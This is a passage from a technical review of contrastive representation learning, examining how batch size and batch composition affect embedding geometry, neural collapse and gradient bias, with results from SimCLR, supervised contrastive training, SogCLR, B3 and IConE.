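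With a fixed partition, the stronger push separates each image from the same few others in every epoch. Images in the same batch end up further apart than the full loss would place them, with a cosine similarity of −1/(m − 1) instead of −1/(n − 1), while nothing controls their distance from images in other batches. With reshuffling, the pairings change before the push has had much effect on any one pair.

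### The five training runs

To see whether smaller batches raise the variance in practice, Lee and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 at batch sizes of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. The network was a ResNet-18 with a two-layer projector and 128 output dimensions, and the temperature was 0.2. They used stochastic gradient descent for 200 epochs, with a learning rate that rose from 0.0375 at a batch size of 32 to 0.6 at 512. They then made two altered copies of each of 5,000 training images and computed the similarities between copies of different images at the projector's output. (The conference poster for *On The Similarities Of Embeddings In Contrastive Learning* gives the same figures but labels them CIFAR-10.)

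The last column of the table gives the theorem's upper limit for a fixed partition of 50,000 images.

| Batch size | Measured variance | Upper limit for a fixed partition |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.1649 | 0.0322 |
| 64 | 0.1505 | 0.0159 |
| 128 | 0.1444 | 0.0079 |
| 256 | 0.1404 | 0.0039 |
| 512 | 0.1396 | 0.0019 |

The variance falls at every step, as Lee and colleagues predicted. They report one value per batch size and no error bars, so the small difference between 256 and 512 could be noise. But five values in random order would match the predicted order only once in 120 times.

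However, the measured variance is five times the theorem's upper limit even at a batch size of 32, and about 70 times the limit at 512. The limits do not strictly apply here, because the program drew its batches at random and the theorem assumes a fixed partition. The theorem also needs at least m − 1 dimensions, so 128 are too few for batches of 256 or 512. In 128 dimensions, no balanced arrangement of 50,000 images can have a variance below about 0.0078, so no network of this kind can meet the limits for those two batch sizes.

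Most of the measured variance must therefore have other sources, which the reference values in the table help to narrow down. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broader categories, such as trees and fish, and one reference value is for a case in which each category sits on a single point.

| Arrangement of the CIFAR-100 training images | Variance |
|---|---|
| As even as possible in 128 dimensions | 0.0078 |
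| Neural collapse, with 100 points in a simplex arrangement | 0.0101 |
| One point per category, with 20 points in a simplex arrangement | 0.0526 |
| SimCLR with batches of 512 | 0.1396 |
| SimCLR with batches of 32 | 0.1649 |

Grouping by class or category cannot explain the measured values. SimCLR's output must be concentrated in a few directions that images from many categories share, perhaps because these directions reflect broad properties such as colour or background. The relation between variance and effective rank implies that the output has an effective rank of at most 7.2 with batches of 512 and 6.1 with batches of 32, out of 128 dimensions. Dimensional collapse is therefore severe at every batch size, and changing the batch size affects it only slightly.

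*Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) also found the same concentration in the singular values of SimCLR's representations of CIFAR-100 test images. A variant of SimCLR that represents each image by a probability distribution had nearly twice as many dominant components as standard SimCLR.

These figures describe the projector's output, so a difference of about one effective direction may mean little for the representations that users keep.

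### The part that depends on batch size

The variance is 0.0253 higher at batch size 32 than at 512. The formula 0.138 + 0.83/(m − 1) matches all five measured values to within 0.001. The theorem's upper limit also shrinks almost in proportion to 1/(m − 1). This similarity is not strong support for the theorem, because the upper limit requires all batches to share one subspace permanently, which randomly drawn batches cannot do.

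The logarithm in InfoNCE could also produce a similar shape. It makes the average loss over small batches differ from the full loss, so the gradient from a small batch is a biased estimate of the full gradient. The gap between the losses shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m once the batches are large. In the example above, this effect reduced the relative emphasis on hard negatives from 55 to 42. A loss that penalises close pairs less should leave more pairs close together, which raises the variance. Cho and colleagues' proof that the two losses share an optimum does not rule this out, because it does not cover 50,000 images in 128 dimensions or a network with a limited number of weights.

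Training conditions could also contribute. All five runs lasted 200 epochs, or about 313,000 updates at a batch size of 32 and 20,000 at 512. Because the learning rate was scaled with the batch size, updates were smaller at small batch sizes and the effect of gradient noise stayed roughly constant. Noise is therefore a less likely explanation here than in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Batch normalisation remains a possible cause, since both the network and the projector used it.

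The learning rate probably worked against the observed trend. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) shows that the gradient of InfoNCE vanishes when all representations lie on one line, and that large steps can drive them there. In its simulation of 50 points in 50 dimensions, a learning rate of 1 made the repulsion between negatives overshoot, and the points collapsed onto a line. If this had mattered in the SimCLR runs, the variance should have risen at batch size 512, where the steps were largest, but it was lowest there.

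Small data sets give some further evidence that batch size matters for methods of this kind. *IConE* (2026) proposes a method that prevents collapse with an explicit orthogonality penalty that does not rely on the batch. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs in 20 classes, the method's results were stable across batch sizes, while methods that depend on the batch got worse as the batch shrank. The comparison used a linear classifier on top of the network, so it does not show whether the other methods had lost dimensions.

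### Penalising the variance

If uneven separation is what makes small batches perform poorly, reducing it should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the loss,

penalty = average over pairs i ≠ j in the batch of (uᵢ·vⱼ + 1/(n − 1))²

where uᵢ and vⱼ are the representations of copies of two different images. They multiply the penalty by a weight λ. It is zero when every pair has the similarity that the simplex arrangement of the whole data set would give it.

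As with the kernel contrastive losses, the penalty's expected value does not depend on the batch size when the batches are random. With 50,000 images the term 1/(n − 1) is negligible, so the penalty is almost equal to the average squared similarity, which is 1 divided by the effective rank. It therefore directly penalizes dimensional collapse.

At λ = 30, it reduced the variance from 0.1649 to 0.1008 with batches of 32 and from 0.1396 to 0.0917 with batches of 512, so the gap between the smallest and largest batches shrank from 0.0253 to 0.0091. With batches of 64, 128 and 256, the variance at λ = 30 was 0.0952, 0.0929 and 0.0921. The upper bound on the effective rank rose from 6.1 to 9.9 with batches of 32 and from 7.2 to 10.9 with batches of 512.

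Batches of 32 with the penalty produced a lower variance than batches of 512 without it, so most of the reduction is unrelated to small batch size. At a batch size of 512, the penalty lowered the variance by 0.048, whereas going from 256 to 512 had changed it by less than 0.001.

The penalty also improved classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every batch size tested, with larger gains for smaller batches. This held for SimCLR and for two losses, DCL and DHEL, that leave certain pairs out of SimCLR's denominator. The larger gains with small batches are the best evidence that uneven separation contributes to the poor performance of small batches. But Lee and colleagues chose λ from seven values between 0.1 and 100, so the penalised runs had an extra setting to tune. A penalty on dimensional collapse could also help small batches more for other reasons.

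Results at different temperatures suggest one such reason. Lee and colleagues compared SimCLR with and without the penalty on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Temperature | SimCLR accuracy (%) | With penalty (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.14 | 69.50 | −0.64 |
| 0.2 | 73.80 | 73.94 | +0.14 |
| 0.3 | 72.30 | 74.04 | +1.74 |
| 0.4 | 69.92 | 73.12 | +3.20 |
| 0.5 | 68.60 | 72.88 | +4.28 |

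The accuracy gain from the penalty grows with the temperature. The paper's text reports the largest gain at 0.3, but that is where accuracy with the penalty peaks. A high temperature weakens the emphasis on close negatives, and the penalty restores some of it because the slope of its squared term grows with similarity. At the lowest temperature, the emphasis is already strong and the penalty slightly lowers accuracy. With each method at its best temperature, the gain is only 0.24 percentage points. On the full ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy from 51.79% to 52.48% after 100 epochs at a temperature of 0.2.

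Lee and colleagues warn that the penalty may also erase real structure. Two photographs of oaks should have more similar representations than an oak and a lorry, but the penalty pushes both pairs toward the same similarity. Its minimum in 128 dimensions is an even spread with a variance of 0.0078, whereas neural collapse has a variance of 0.0101, so at full strength the penalty would work against grouping the images by class. The networks' variance is so far above both values that a moderate penalty can remove much of it before this conflict becomes unavoidable. It is unknown how much of the removed variance carried information about the images, and Lee and colleagues leave separating the informative variance from the rest to future work.

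## Fixed, reshuffled and bound batches in supervised contrastive training

Changing the batch size simultaneously changes the number of updates, the noise in each gradient and which images appear together in a batch. In *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) kept the batch size at 128 and varied how they grouped images into batches. Networks trained on one fixed partition did not reach the predicted arrangement of class means, but those trained on reshuffled batches came much closer.

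### Right angles instead of a simplex

Their networks apply a final ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rescale the output to length one. The representations therefore have no negative coordinates, so the inner product of any two is never negative. The simplex arrangement requires negative inner products, so these networks cannot produce it.

Kini and colleagues studied the loss of Khosla and colleagues in the free-vector model, with no negative coordinates allowed. They proved that, at the optimum, all images of a class are at one point and the class means are perpendicular to each other. Two vectors without negative coordinates are perpendicular only if no coordinate is positive in both, so each class has its own set of coordinates. This takes at least C dimensions for C classes, one more than the simplex needs.

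As in the proof by Jiang and colleagues, Jensen's inequality replaces individual similarities with averages. An anchor's average similarity to its classmates is at most 1, and with a ReLU its average similarity to other classes is at least 0. An anchor from a class with n_c of the n images therefore has an average loss of at least

log ( n_c − 1 + (n − n_c) exp(−1/τ) )

A ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 handwritten digits in a single batch converged to this bound, with equal and with unequal classes.

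Class sizes affect the minimum loss but not the arrangement. Zero is the lowest possible inner product for every pair of classes, and all pairs can reach it together, so a large class gains nothing by crowding small ones. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues extended the result to a wide family of contrastive losses and to any number of negatives. For InfoNCE with an average over negatives from other classes, the minimum is log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.3133, compared with 0.3106 for the simplex of 100 classes. (Their theorem gives the same minimum for negatives from all classes. The true minimum is higher there, because some negatives share the anchor's class, but the perpendicular arrangement is still optimal.)

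Perpendicular class means are not quite neural collapse as defined here, but subtracting their average turns them into a simplex arrangement, up to scale. With 100 classes, the angles between means in the two arrangements differ by only 0.6 degrees. The centred means also fill C − 1 directions evenly, so there is no dimensional collapse.

### Batches with compatible optima

Kini and colleagues explain the advantage of right angles using an example with three classes and the batches {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. If each class has one image, with a flipped copy as its positive, and τ = 1, the loss on a batch depends only on the angle between its two classes.

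| Angle between the two classes | Average loss per anchor |
|---|---|
| 180° | 0.240 |
| 120° | 0.369 |
| 90° | 0.551 |

Without a ReLU, each batch's loss is lowest when its two classes point in opposite directions. But if class 1 is opposite both class 2 and class 3, then classes 2 and 3 coincide, which is the worst arrangement for the batch {2, 3}. The best compromise is 120 degrees between every pair, and no batch reaches its minimum. With a ReLU, each batch's loss is lowest when its two classes are 90 degrees apart, and three perpendicular vectors achieve this for all three batches.

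Larger batches behave the same way. Without a ReLU, the best angle in a batch depends on how many classes it contains and in what proportions. *Dissecting Supervised Constrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) therefore had to assume training on every possible batch of a given size to prove that the simplex is optimal for balanced classes. With a ReLU, the best angle is always a right angle, so the perpendicular arrangement minimises the loss on any batch. Jiang and colleagues' claim that a fixed partition leaves the optimum unchanged is therefore true with a ReLU, although it is false for the simplex.

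Whether batches agree on the best arrangement also affects gradient noise, a point Kini and colleagues do not make. At the perpendicular arrangement, every batch has zero gradient, so small batches cannot push the network away from it. At a simplex arrangement, the gradient is zero only when averaged over many batches, and a single batch with 27 of 100 classes still pushes the class means out of position. Repeating the experiment of Jiang and colleagues at a batch size of 32 with a final ReLU would therefore help show whether noise kept their networks from settling.

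### Which images have to meet

The perpendicular arrangement is always an optimum with a ReLU, but it may not be the only one. Kini and colleagues describe the possible meetings with a batch interaction graph. Each training image is a node, and an edge joins two images if some batch contains both. They proved that the perpendicular arrangement is the only optimum exactly when

1. within each class, a chain of edges connects any two images by way of images of that class, and
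2. for every two classes, at least one edge joins an image of one to an image of the other.

Images of one class that share a batch must coincide at the optimum, so the chains force the whole class onto one point. Once two classes have each shrunk to a point, a single meeting between them is enough to fix the right angle. (The theorem needs a small correction for batches that contain only one class. Their loss is just as low when the images are at right angles to each other as when they coincide, so such batches cannot supply the links in a chain.)

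Classes 2 and 3 can merge if the example above omits the batch {2, 3}. With a ReLU, both must still be perpendicular to class 1, but the angle between them no longer affects the loss, so they may sit on the same point. Without a ReLU, they must share a point, because the loss is lowest when both are opposite class 1.

With fixed batches, a class can also split between two points. Suppose a dataset has four oaks, two maples and two pines. One batch always contains oaks 1 and 2 with the maples, and the other always contains oaks 3 and 4 with the pines. If oaks 1 and 2 and the pines are at (1, 0), and oaks 3 and 4 and the maples are at (0, 1), both batches have their minimum loss, but each half of the oaks coincides with another class. The three class means lie on a line, so this optimum is also a dimensional collapse. Kini and colleagues draw a similar example with three classes and two batches.

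In a fixed partition, no image belongs to two batches, so no chain leads from one batch to another. The condition on chains therefore fails whenever a class has images in more than one batch, which is practically always. Smaller batches split each class into more groups. On balanced CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per class, batches of 1,024 split each class into 49 groups of about 100 images, and batches of 128 split it into 391 groups of about 13. For training without labels, *On The Similarities Of Embeddings In Contrastive Learning* attributes the uneven separation of images to the same lack of links between fixed batches.

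The condition that every two classes share a batch is easy to satisfy with large classes but not with small ones. Kini and colleagues tested data sets in which half of the classes keep all their images and the other half keep 1/R of theirs. At R = 100 on CIFAR-100, 50 classes have five images each. The table gives the probability, calculated here for a random fixed partition, that two of these small classes never share a batch.

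| Batch size | Two given small classes never meet |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 36% |
| 512 | 60% |
| 128 | 88% |
| 32 | 97% |

### Two ways to link the batches

Reshuffling draws a new partition every epoch, and each partition adds edges to the graph. The average loss over all possible shuffles covers every pair of images, so it meets both conditions. Kini and colleagues call this only a rough justification, since a real run goes through a few hundred shuffles at most.

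The paper's batch-binding method works even with a fixed partition into batches. It selects one image from each class and adds these same images to every batch. Any two oak images, for example, are then linked because both are compared with the shared oak image, and the shared images of different classes are compared with each other in every batch.

How much either method matters depends on class size. The following estimates are for CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 photographs, not counting flipped copies. The small class has 50 images, at R = 100.

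| | Balanced data, any class | R = 100, small class |
|---|---|---|
| Average images of the class per batch | 12.8 | 0.25 |
| Groups under a fixed partition | 391 | about 44 |
| Epochs of reshuffling until chains link the class | 2 | about 35 |
| Average images per batch after binding | 13.8 | 1.25 |

Two epochs of reshuffling will almost certainly link all 5,000 images of a balanced class. A small class needs about 35 epochs for a 99% chance of linking all its images, and the links are weak because two given images share a batch only about once in 200 epochs.

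### The three schemes on CIFAR-10

Kini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 512 output dimensions and a temperature of 0.1 on balanced and unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10. In their standard setup, such networks train for 350 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.1, and each image comes with a flipped copy, so no anchor lacks a positive. They measured the distance from the perpendicular arrangement as

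distance = ‖ G/‖G‖ − I/‖I‖ ‖

where G is the matrix of inner products between class means, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With ten classes, the distance is 0 for perpendicular class means of equal length, 0.32 for a simplex arrangement and 1.17 if all class means coincide. The paper plots the results without printing the values.

With a fixed partition, the distance did not approach zero, and it stayed largest at high imbalance. With reshuffling, the distance got closer to zero, though it jumped up in some epochs. With a fixed partition plus the ten shared images, the distance fell quickly and steadily.

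The fixed and reshuffled runs had the same batch size and number of updates, so the difference between them comes from the composition of the batches. Missing links may not be the whole cause, however. Under a fixed partition, batch normalisation always rescales an image with the same other images, and repeating identical batches may hamper the optimiser for reasons unrelated to contrast. Training a classifier with cross-entropy on the same fixed batches would be a useful control, since its loss doesn't depend on which images share a batch.

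Batch-binding also changes the class balance within batches, as well as the links. At R = 100, a batch contains an average of 1.25 images from a small class with batch-binding and 0.25 without it, so part of the benefit may come from more balanced batches. The balanced runs are better evidence of the links' effect, because the shared images add only 8% to each class in those runs.

The theorem doesn't explain why imbalance made the fixed partition worse, since the chains are missing with balanced data too. A likely reason is that a real network gives similar images similar representations, which links groups that never share a batch. A class with 5,000 images probably has many more of these links than a class with 50.

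### Other networks and more classes

Shared images also help networks without a final ReLU. On balanced CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and no ReLU, Kini and colleagues found that adding them brought the class means considerably closer to the simplex arrangement. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because without a ReLU the optimum varies from batch to batch, but images that appear in every batch still give all batches common reference points. This experiment is their closest to those of Jiang and colleagues, and it suggests that a network can fall short of neural collapse because of how its batches are composed.

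A ResNet-18 trained on unbalanced CIFAR-100 had difficulty approaching the perpendicular arrangement, even with reshuffled batches of 1,024 and 500 epochs. At R = 100, a class with five images is absent from about 81% of these batches. Large batches evidently do not guarantee the predicted geometry if some classes are rare enough. Shared images helped, most when half of the classes were very small.

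A larger network, ResNet-34, trained with shared images, approached the perpendicular arrangement on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at every level of imbalance. The average cosine between class means mostly ended around 0.01. Kini and colleagues show no comparable measurements without shared images for Tiny ImageNet, so it is unknown how much batch-binding contributed there.

A small network seems to need more than reshuffling. DenseNet-40, with about 200,000 weights, converged slowly, so its batch size was reduced to 128 to get more updates per epoch. Even with reshuffling, it then did not always reach the perpendicular arrangement under strong imbalance. Sharing images across batches helped markedly on CIFAR-10 and less on the easier handwritten digits.

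More recent measurements also show that training falls further short of the ideal simplex when there are more classes. Koromilas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the ordinary supervised contrastive loss on balanced data and computed the effective rank of the class means from the entropy of their singular values. It was 9.0 out of a possible 9 on CIFAR-10 but only 66.7 out of 99 on CIFAR-100. They did not vary the composition of the batches, so pairs that never share a batch are only one possible cause of the shortfall.

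In the one direct test, better geometry did not improve accuracy. Kini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with gradually declining class sizes, using reshuffled batches of 128 with and without shared images, and ran each setup five times. At R = 10, test accuracy was 85.03% with shared images and 85.04% without. At R = 100, it was 68.08% with shared images and 67.75% without. Both differences are well within the variation between runs.

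### The cost of one image per class

Batch-binding is cheap when the batch is much larger than the number of classes, and expensive otherwise.

| Data set and batch size | Shared images | Increase in batch size |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 128 | 10 | 8% |
| CIFAR-100, 1,024 | 100 | 10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1,024 | 200 | 20% |
| ImageNet, 1,024 | 1,000 | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, 32 | 100 | 313% |

The last row is a realistic case. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) reports training on CIFAR-100 with batches of 32 and attributes the low accuracy to batches having far fewer images than there are classes. Batch-binding would add the same 100 images to each batch, for a total of 132. Those 100 images are 0.2% of the training set, but they would make up three quarters of every batch and take most of the computation.

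The two conditions don't require every batch to contain every class. Successive batches could, for example, share a few images and rotate through the classes, which would build the same chains with less computation. Kini and colleagues leave efficient schemes for many classes to future work. Nguyen and colleagues say they reshuffle to avoid groups that never interact, but they do not compare batching schemes.

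## Methods that make up for missing negatives in small batches

Kini and colleagues supplied missing comparisons by adding the same images to every batch. Other methods take them from stored representations or from a table that covers the whole data set, or choose batches better. If these methods restore good geometry at a small batch size, batch size matters only because it supplies comparisons. Testing this requires measuring the geometry, but most papers on these methods, with *IConE* as the main exception, report only accuracy, which can improve without the representations moving closer to neural collapse.

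### How the logarithm biases the gradient

The contrastive loss contains the logarithm of a sum over negatives, and training estimates that sum from one batch. The batch mean of exp(similarity/τ) equals the mean over the whole data set when averaged over random batches. The logarithm of the batch mean is too low on average, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. The average loss over small batches and its gradient therefore differ from the full loss and its gradient. Researchers call the difference in gradients "gradient bias".

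Suppose half of an anchor's negatives are hard, with exp(similarity/τ) equal to 9, and half are easy, with a value of 1. At τ = 0.2, their similarities differ by 0.44. If we leave the positive out of the sum for simplicity, the full loss contains the log of the mean value, log 5, or 1.61. With one negative per batch, half of the batches give log 9 and half give log 1, so the average is 1.10.

| Negatives per batch | Average logarithm | Share of the push on hard negatives |
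|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 70% |
| 8 | 1.56 | 88% |
| All | 1.61 | 90% |

The loss pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to the exponential of their similarity, divided by the sum of these exponentials over the batch's negatives. A negative that is alone in its batch therefore gets the whole push, whether it is hard or easy. If hard and easy negatives are equally common, and the hard ones would get 90% of the total push when all of them share a batch, they get only half when each negative is in its own batch.

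The bias is already small with eight negatives, because almost every batch contains several hard ones. When hard negatives are rare, keeping the bias small requires much larger batches. If one negative in 100 has similarity 0.8 and the others have similarity 0, again at τ = 0.2, the hard ones account for 36% of the push in the full loss, 34% in batches with 511 negatives and 18% in batches with 31. Gradient bias is therefore largely the same effect as the weakening of hard negatives.

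In supervised training on random batches, the optimum is neural collapse at every batch size. A small batch can only make that optimum harder to reach.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Why do We Need Large Batchsizes in Contrastive Learning?*, attributed the poor results of small batches to gradient bias. Their method, DeCL, gives each image an auxiliary number u and replaces the logarithm in the contrastive loss with u times the average exponential. When u is fixed, the loss is a sum over negatives, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. DeCL samples u from a distribution that depends on an estimate of the average exponential.

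On CIFAR-10, after 300 epochs, DeCL raised accuracy from 81.8% to 85.9% with batches of 64 and from 86.8% to 87.7% with batches of 512. The gap between the two batch sizes shrank from 5.0 points to 1.8. A batch of 64 nearly always contains all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the improvement cannot come from making up for missing classes. On ImageNet, a network trained with DeCL in batches of 2,304 reached 76.8%, compared with 76.7% for MoCo-v3, an established method, with batches of 4,096. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' table, a ResNet-50 with batches of 512 did worse with DeCL (67.7% against 68.2%), although they write that DeCL did better in all cases. These results only measure accuracy, so they don't show how DeCL affected the geometry of the representations.

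### Remembering the denominator

SogCLR, which Yuan and colleagues published the same year, corrects the bias by storing one number per training image. It works in three steps.

1. For each image in the batch, the program computes the average exponential over the batch's negatives.
2. It mixes this value into the image's stored number: new number = (1 − γ) × old number + γ × batch value.
3. It divides the push on each negative by the stored number instead of the current batch's value.

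In the two-value example, the stored number should settle near 5. A hard negative then gets a push of 9/5, and an easy one gets 1/5. Over many batches, the hard negatives receive 90% of the total push, as in the full loss, even though each batch still has only one negative.

Yuan and colleagues also analysed how close each method gets to a point where the gradient of the full loss is zero. Their upper bound for SimCLR includes a term proportional to 1/B that longer training does not shrink. They conclude that SimCLR's error is at least this large, but an upper bound cannot establish that. In the bound for SogCLR, longer training removes the corresponding term, and what remains depends only on how differently the network represents two altered copies of one image.

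They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 800 epochs and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on top of it.

| Batch size | SimCLR (%) | SogCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| 256 | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| 512 | 67.4 | 69.6 |

SimCLR needed a batch size of 8,192 to reach 69.3% accuracy. If SogCLR's gain comes from correcting the bias, small batches suffered more from wrongly weighted negatives than from having too few.

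One of the paper's experiments casts doubt on that explanation. With γ = 1, the program keeps none of the old number, and accuracy at a batch size of 256 was 66.5%. With γ = 0.99, it keeps 1%, and accuracy was 69.2%, close to the best result of 69.4% at γ = 0.7. Such a small change in γ should make almost no difference. The figures for γ = 1 equal SimCLR's at all four training lengths, so they may be SimCLR's results. SimCLR's loss normally includes the positive in the denominator and SogCLR's leaves it out. This difference may account for part of the gain.

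Later research has mostly concerned image–text training, in which a network learns to match pictures with their captions. Wei, Lin and Yang (2025), in *NeuCLIP*, point out that SogCLR and its image–text successor FastCLIP refresh each stored number only when its image comes up. The optimisation error therefore grows with the ratio of data set size to batch size. They start from the identity

log g = minimum over α of ( e^(−α) g + α − 1 )

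where g is the average exponential and the best α is log g itself. For a fixed α the expression is linear in g, which removes the bias. With α = log 5 in the example above, the two kinds of batch give 0.81 and 2.41, and their average is 1.61, exactly the full value. NeuCLIP trains a small network to predict α from the representations, so it does not have to store a separate number for each image. Wei and colleagues report better estimates of the denominator and better performance on data sets of millions to billions of pairs. Neither measure describes the geometry.

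An experiment with a method of this kind could separate two explanations for the failure that Jiang and colleagues observed at a batch size of 32. Correcting the weights doesn't change the number of classes in the batch, which is about 27, or the shortage of examples that share a class. If neural collapse returned after the correction, the weak emphasis on hard negatives probably caused the failure.

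### Queues and sigmoid losses

A memory queue adds actual negatives by storing representations from earlier batches to compare with each new anchor. MoCo, the best-known method of this kind, computes the stored representations with a slowly changing copy of the network so that older and newer ones remain comparable. Chen and colleagues chose large batches for SimCLR instead of such a queue. Yuan and colleagues quote 71.1% accuracy on ImageNet for the second version of MoCo with batches of 256, which is higher than SimCLR reached with batches of 8,192. This comparison again covers only accuracy, and the two methods differ in more than how they supply negatives.

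Queues do not always remove the dependence on batch size. In the medical experiments of *IConE*, MoCo had a queue of 4,096, but its accuracy on three-dimensional scans still fell from 57.2% at a batch size of 64 to 50.8% at 4. The queue may have been too long for the data. Each dataset of scans has fewer than 2,000, so the queue would contain old representations of the anchor, which MoCo would treat as negatives.

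Sigmoid losses remove the logarithm of a sum. SigLIP, an image–text method, classifies each image–caption pair separately as matching or not. Its loss is a sum over pairs, so it doesn't have the gradient bias described above. According to Wei and colleagues, it still needs a large batch for competitive results. If that is right, gradient bias cannot be the only reason for large batches. Batch size also changes the balance between positives and negatives. A batch of B pairs contains B matches and B(B − 1) mismatches, so a larger batch gives the mismatches more weight unless the loss compensates.

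Large batches may also help for reasons unrelated to negatives. *The Effect of Batch Size on Contrastive Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2024) cites an experiment in which as few as two negatives per anchor gave better performance, and takes this as a sign that batch size itself matters. But even with few negatives per anchor, a large batch can provide variety, because different anchors can have different negatives. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 offers a cleaner test because it takes an anchor's negatives from the same recording, so batch size affects neither their number nor their quality. Any benefit from larger batches there must have another cause, such as less noise in the gradient.

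### Batches of mutually similar examples

*Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* introduces B3, a method that keeps the batch small and fills it with better negatives. Each training example pairs a query with a matching target, such as a question about a picture with the right answer. Before training starts, the program builds the batches as follows.

1. A teacher, an existing model of the same kind, ranks all targets in the training set by their similarity to each query.
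2. The program skips the top 30 for retrieval tasks or the top 70 for questions about images, because many of them would be correct answers too. It keeps the next 100.
3. These choices form a graph, in which an edge means that two examples would be strong negatives for each other.
4. A graph-partitioning algorithm divides the examples into clusters of equal size, with as few edges as possible between clusters.
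5. Each batch combines several clusters drawn at random.

Thirukovalluru, Meng and colleagues tested their method, B3, on 36 image-and-text tasks, starting from a pretrained model with about two billion weights. B3 beat random batches by more than 14 percentage points at the smallest batch sizes, which started at 32, but by only 2.5 points at 1,024. With batches of 64, B3 scored higher than the best earlier model of the same size, which had reached 65.2%. Random batches needed a size of 1,024 to reach 65.35%. This pattern would be expected if small random batches mainly lack hard negatives, since a large random batch already contains some.

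Better batches helped more than additional hard negatives. At a batch size of 1,024, random batches with five mined negatives per query reached 67.1%, while B3 reached 67.9% with about half the computation. A stronger teacher made almost no difference. Keeping more of the top-ranked targets lowered accuracy, especially in small batches, which suggests that false negatives are more harmful there.

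A theorem in the paper bounds the gap between the full loss and the batch loss, and this bound falls as the batch captures more of the query's strongest negatives. The bound shows the direction of the effect but is too loose to estimate its size. Even when a batch contains the K strongest negatives among N examples, the bound is still log(N/K) per query, or 7.4 for K = 32 and N = 50,000, although the true gap could be close to zero.

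The paper reports accuracy but not the geometry of the trained model. This matters especially for B3, which could improve accuracy while making the geometry less regular. The teacher's clusters are fixed, so two examples in the same cluster always share a batch, while examples in different clusters rarely do. With clusters of 32, the best size tested at a batch size of 512, a batch of 64 would hold only two clusters. In the free-vector model with enough dimensions, permanently favoring some pairs in this way moves the optimum away from the simplex arrangement, whereas high-loss batch selection does not.

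### The spectrum of a batch and the size of the gradient

Ochieng tried to predict from a batch's composition how large the gradient will be. The relevant quantity is the batch's spectrum, the eigenvalues of the average of zzᵀ over its members. The largest eigenvalue for the negatives, σ, is 1/d if they fill all d dimensions evenly and 1 if they all lie on one line. Let p be the positive's share of the denominator and N the number of negatives. Ochieng's upper limit for the average squared gradient with respect to an anchor is then, for a nearly constant p,

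(3(1 − p)²/τ²) × (1 + 1/N + σ/τ² + cσ²/τ⁴)

where c is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. The number of negatives appears explicitly only in the term 1/N, which is already small for N = 31. Most of the variation comes from σ, so the formula suggests that a batch's composition matters more than its size.

The formula is too loose to support that conclusion. The gradient equals (1 − p)/τ times the difference between two vectors of length at most one, so its squared length never exceeds 4(1 − p)²/τ², whatever the spectrum. At τ = 0.1, Ochieng's limit is higher than this simple one whenever σ exceeds about 0.003. In training runs at that temperature, σ peaked between 0.87 and 0.97. All measured gradients in a run on ImageNet stayed below Ochieng's limit, but at such values of σ the simple limit already guarantees this.

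Ochieng trained SimCLR on 100 ImageNet classes with batches of 512, choosing each batch from a pool of candidates by its effective rank. Training loss fell somewhat faster with the most diverse batches than with random ones, and fastest with the least diverse. Final accuracy was about 69% for every method, over five runs each. In separate runs, values of σ above 0.99 regularly came before a complete collapse, so the least diverse batches left the smallest margin before collapse.

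Ochieng measured the geometry of batches during training, not of the class means. In a test on CIFAR-10, the target range for a "balanced" batch was an effective rank of 1.05 to 1.15, whereas ten classes at neural collapse would have an effective rank of 9. The measure does not subtract the average representation, so a direction common to all images may explain part of this difference, but batches with these values are still far from a simplex arrangement. Each experiment used a fixed batch size of 256, 512 or 4,096, so the results do not show whether better composition could make up for a batch size as small as 32.

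### A table that covers the whole data set

Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) ran the most direct test in *IConE*, training networks with batches as small as a single image. Their method keeps a table with one adjustable vector for each training image and uses three loss terms.

1. Two altered copies of an image attract each other.
2. Both copies and the image's own vector in the table attract each other.
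3. Vectors in the table repel each other. The penalty is the average of max(0, similarity)² over all pairs in the data set.

The third term resembles the variance penalty that Lee and colleagues added to SimCLR, but it covers every pair at every update, not just the pairs in the batch. The loss only pulls the network's outputs toward the vectors in the table. The network still spreads the images out because those vectors stay apart regardless of which images are in the batch. Users discard the table after training.

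Almpanakis and Kreshuk tested batch sizes from 1 to 64 on small medical data sets, seven of two-dimensional images and six of three-dimensional scans. They trained every method for 100 epochs and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows how often a scan's nearest neighbour had the right class, with classes weighted equally.

| Method | Batch of 4 (%) | Batch of 16 (%) | Batch of 64 (%) |
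|---|---|---|---|
| IConE | 63.6 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| DIET | 55.6 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| SimCLR | 49.9 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| MoCo, second version | 50.8 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| VICReg | 50.8 | 55.9 | 59.1 |

DIET trains a classifier that treats every image as its own class, so it too compares each image with the whole data set at every update. Its accuracy changed little with batch size, though it was lower than IConE's. VICReg has no negatives and prevents collapse by penalising low variance and correlated coordinates within the batch. Its accuracy fell the most in small batches.

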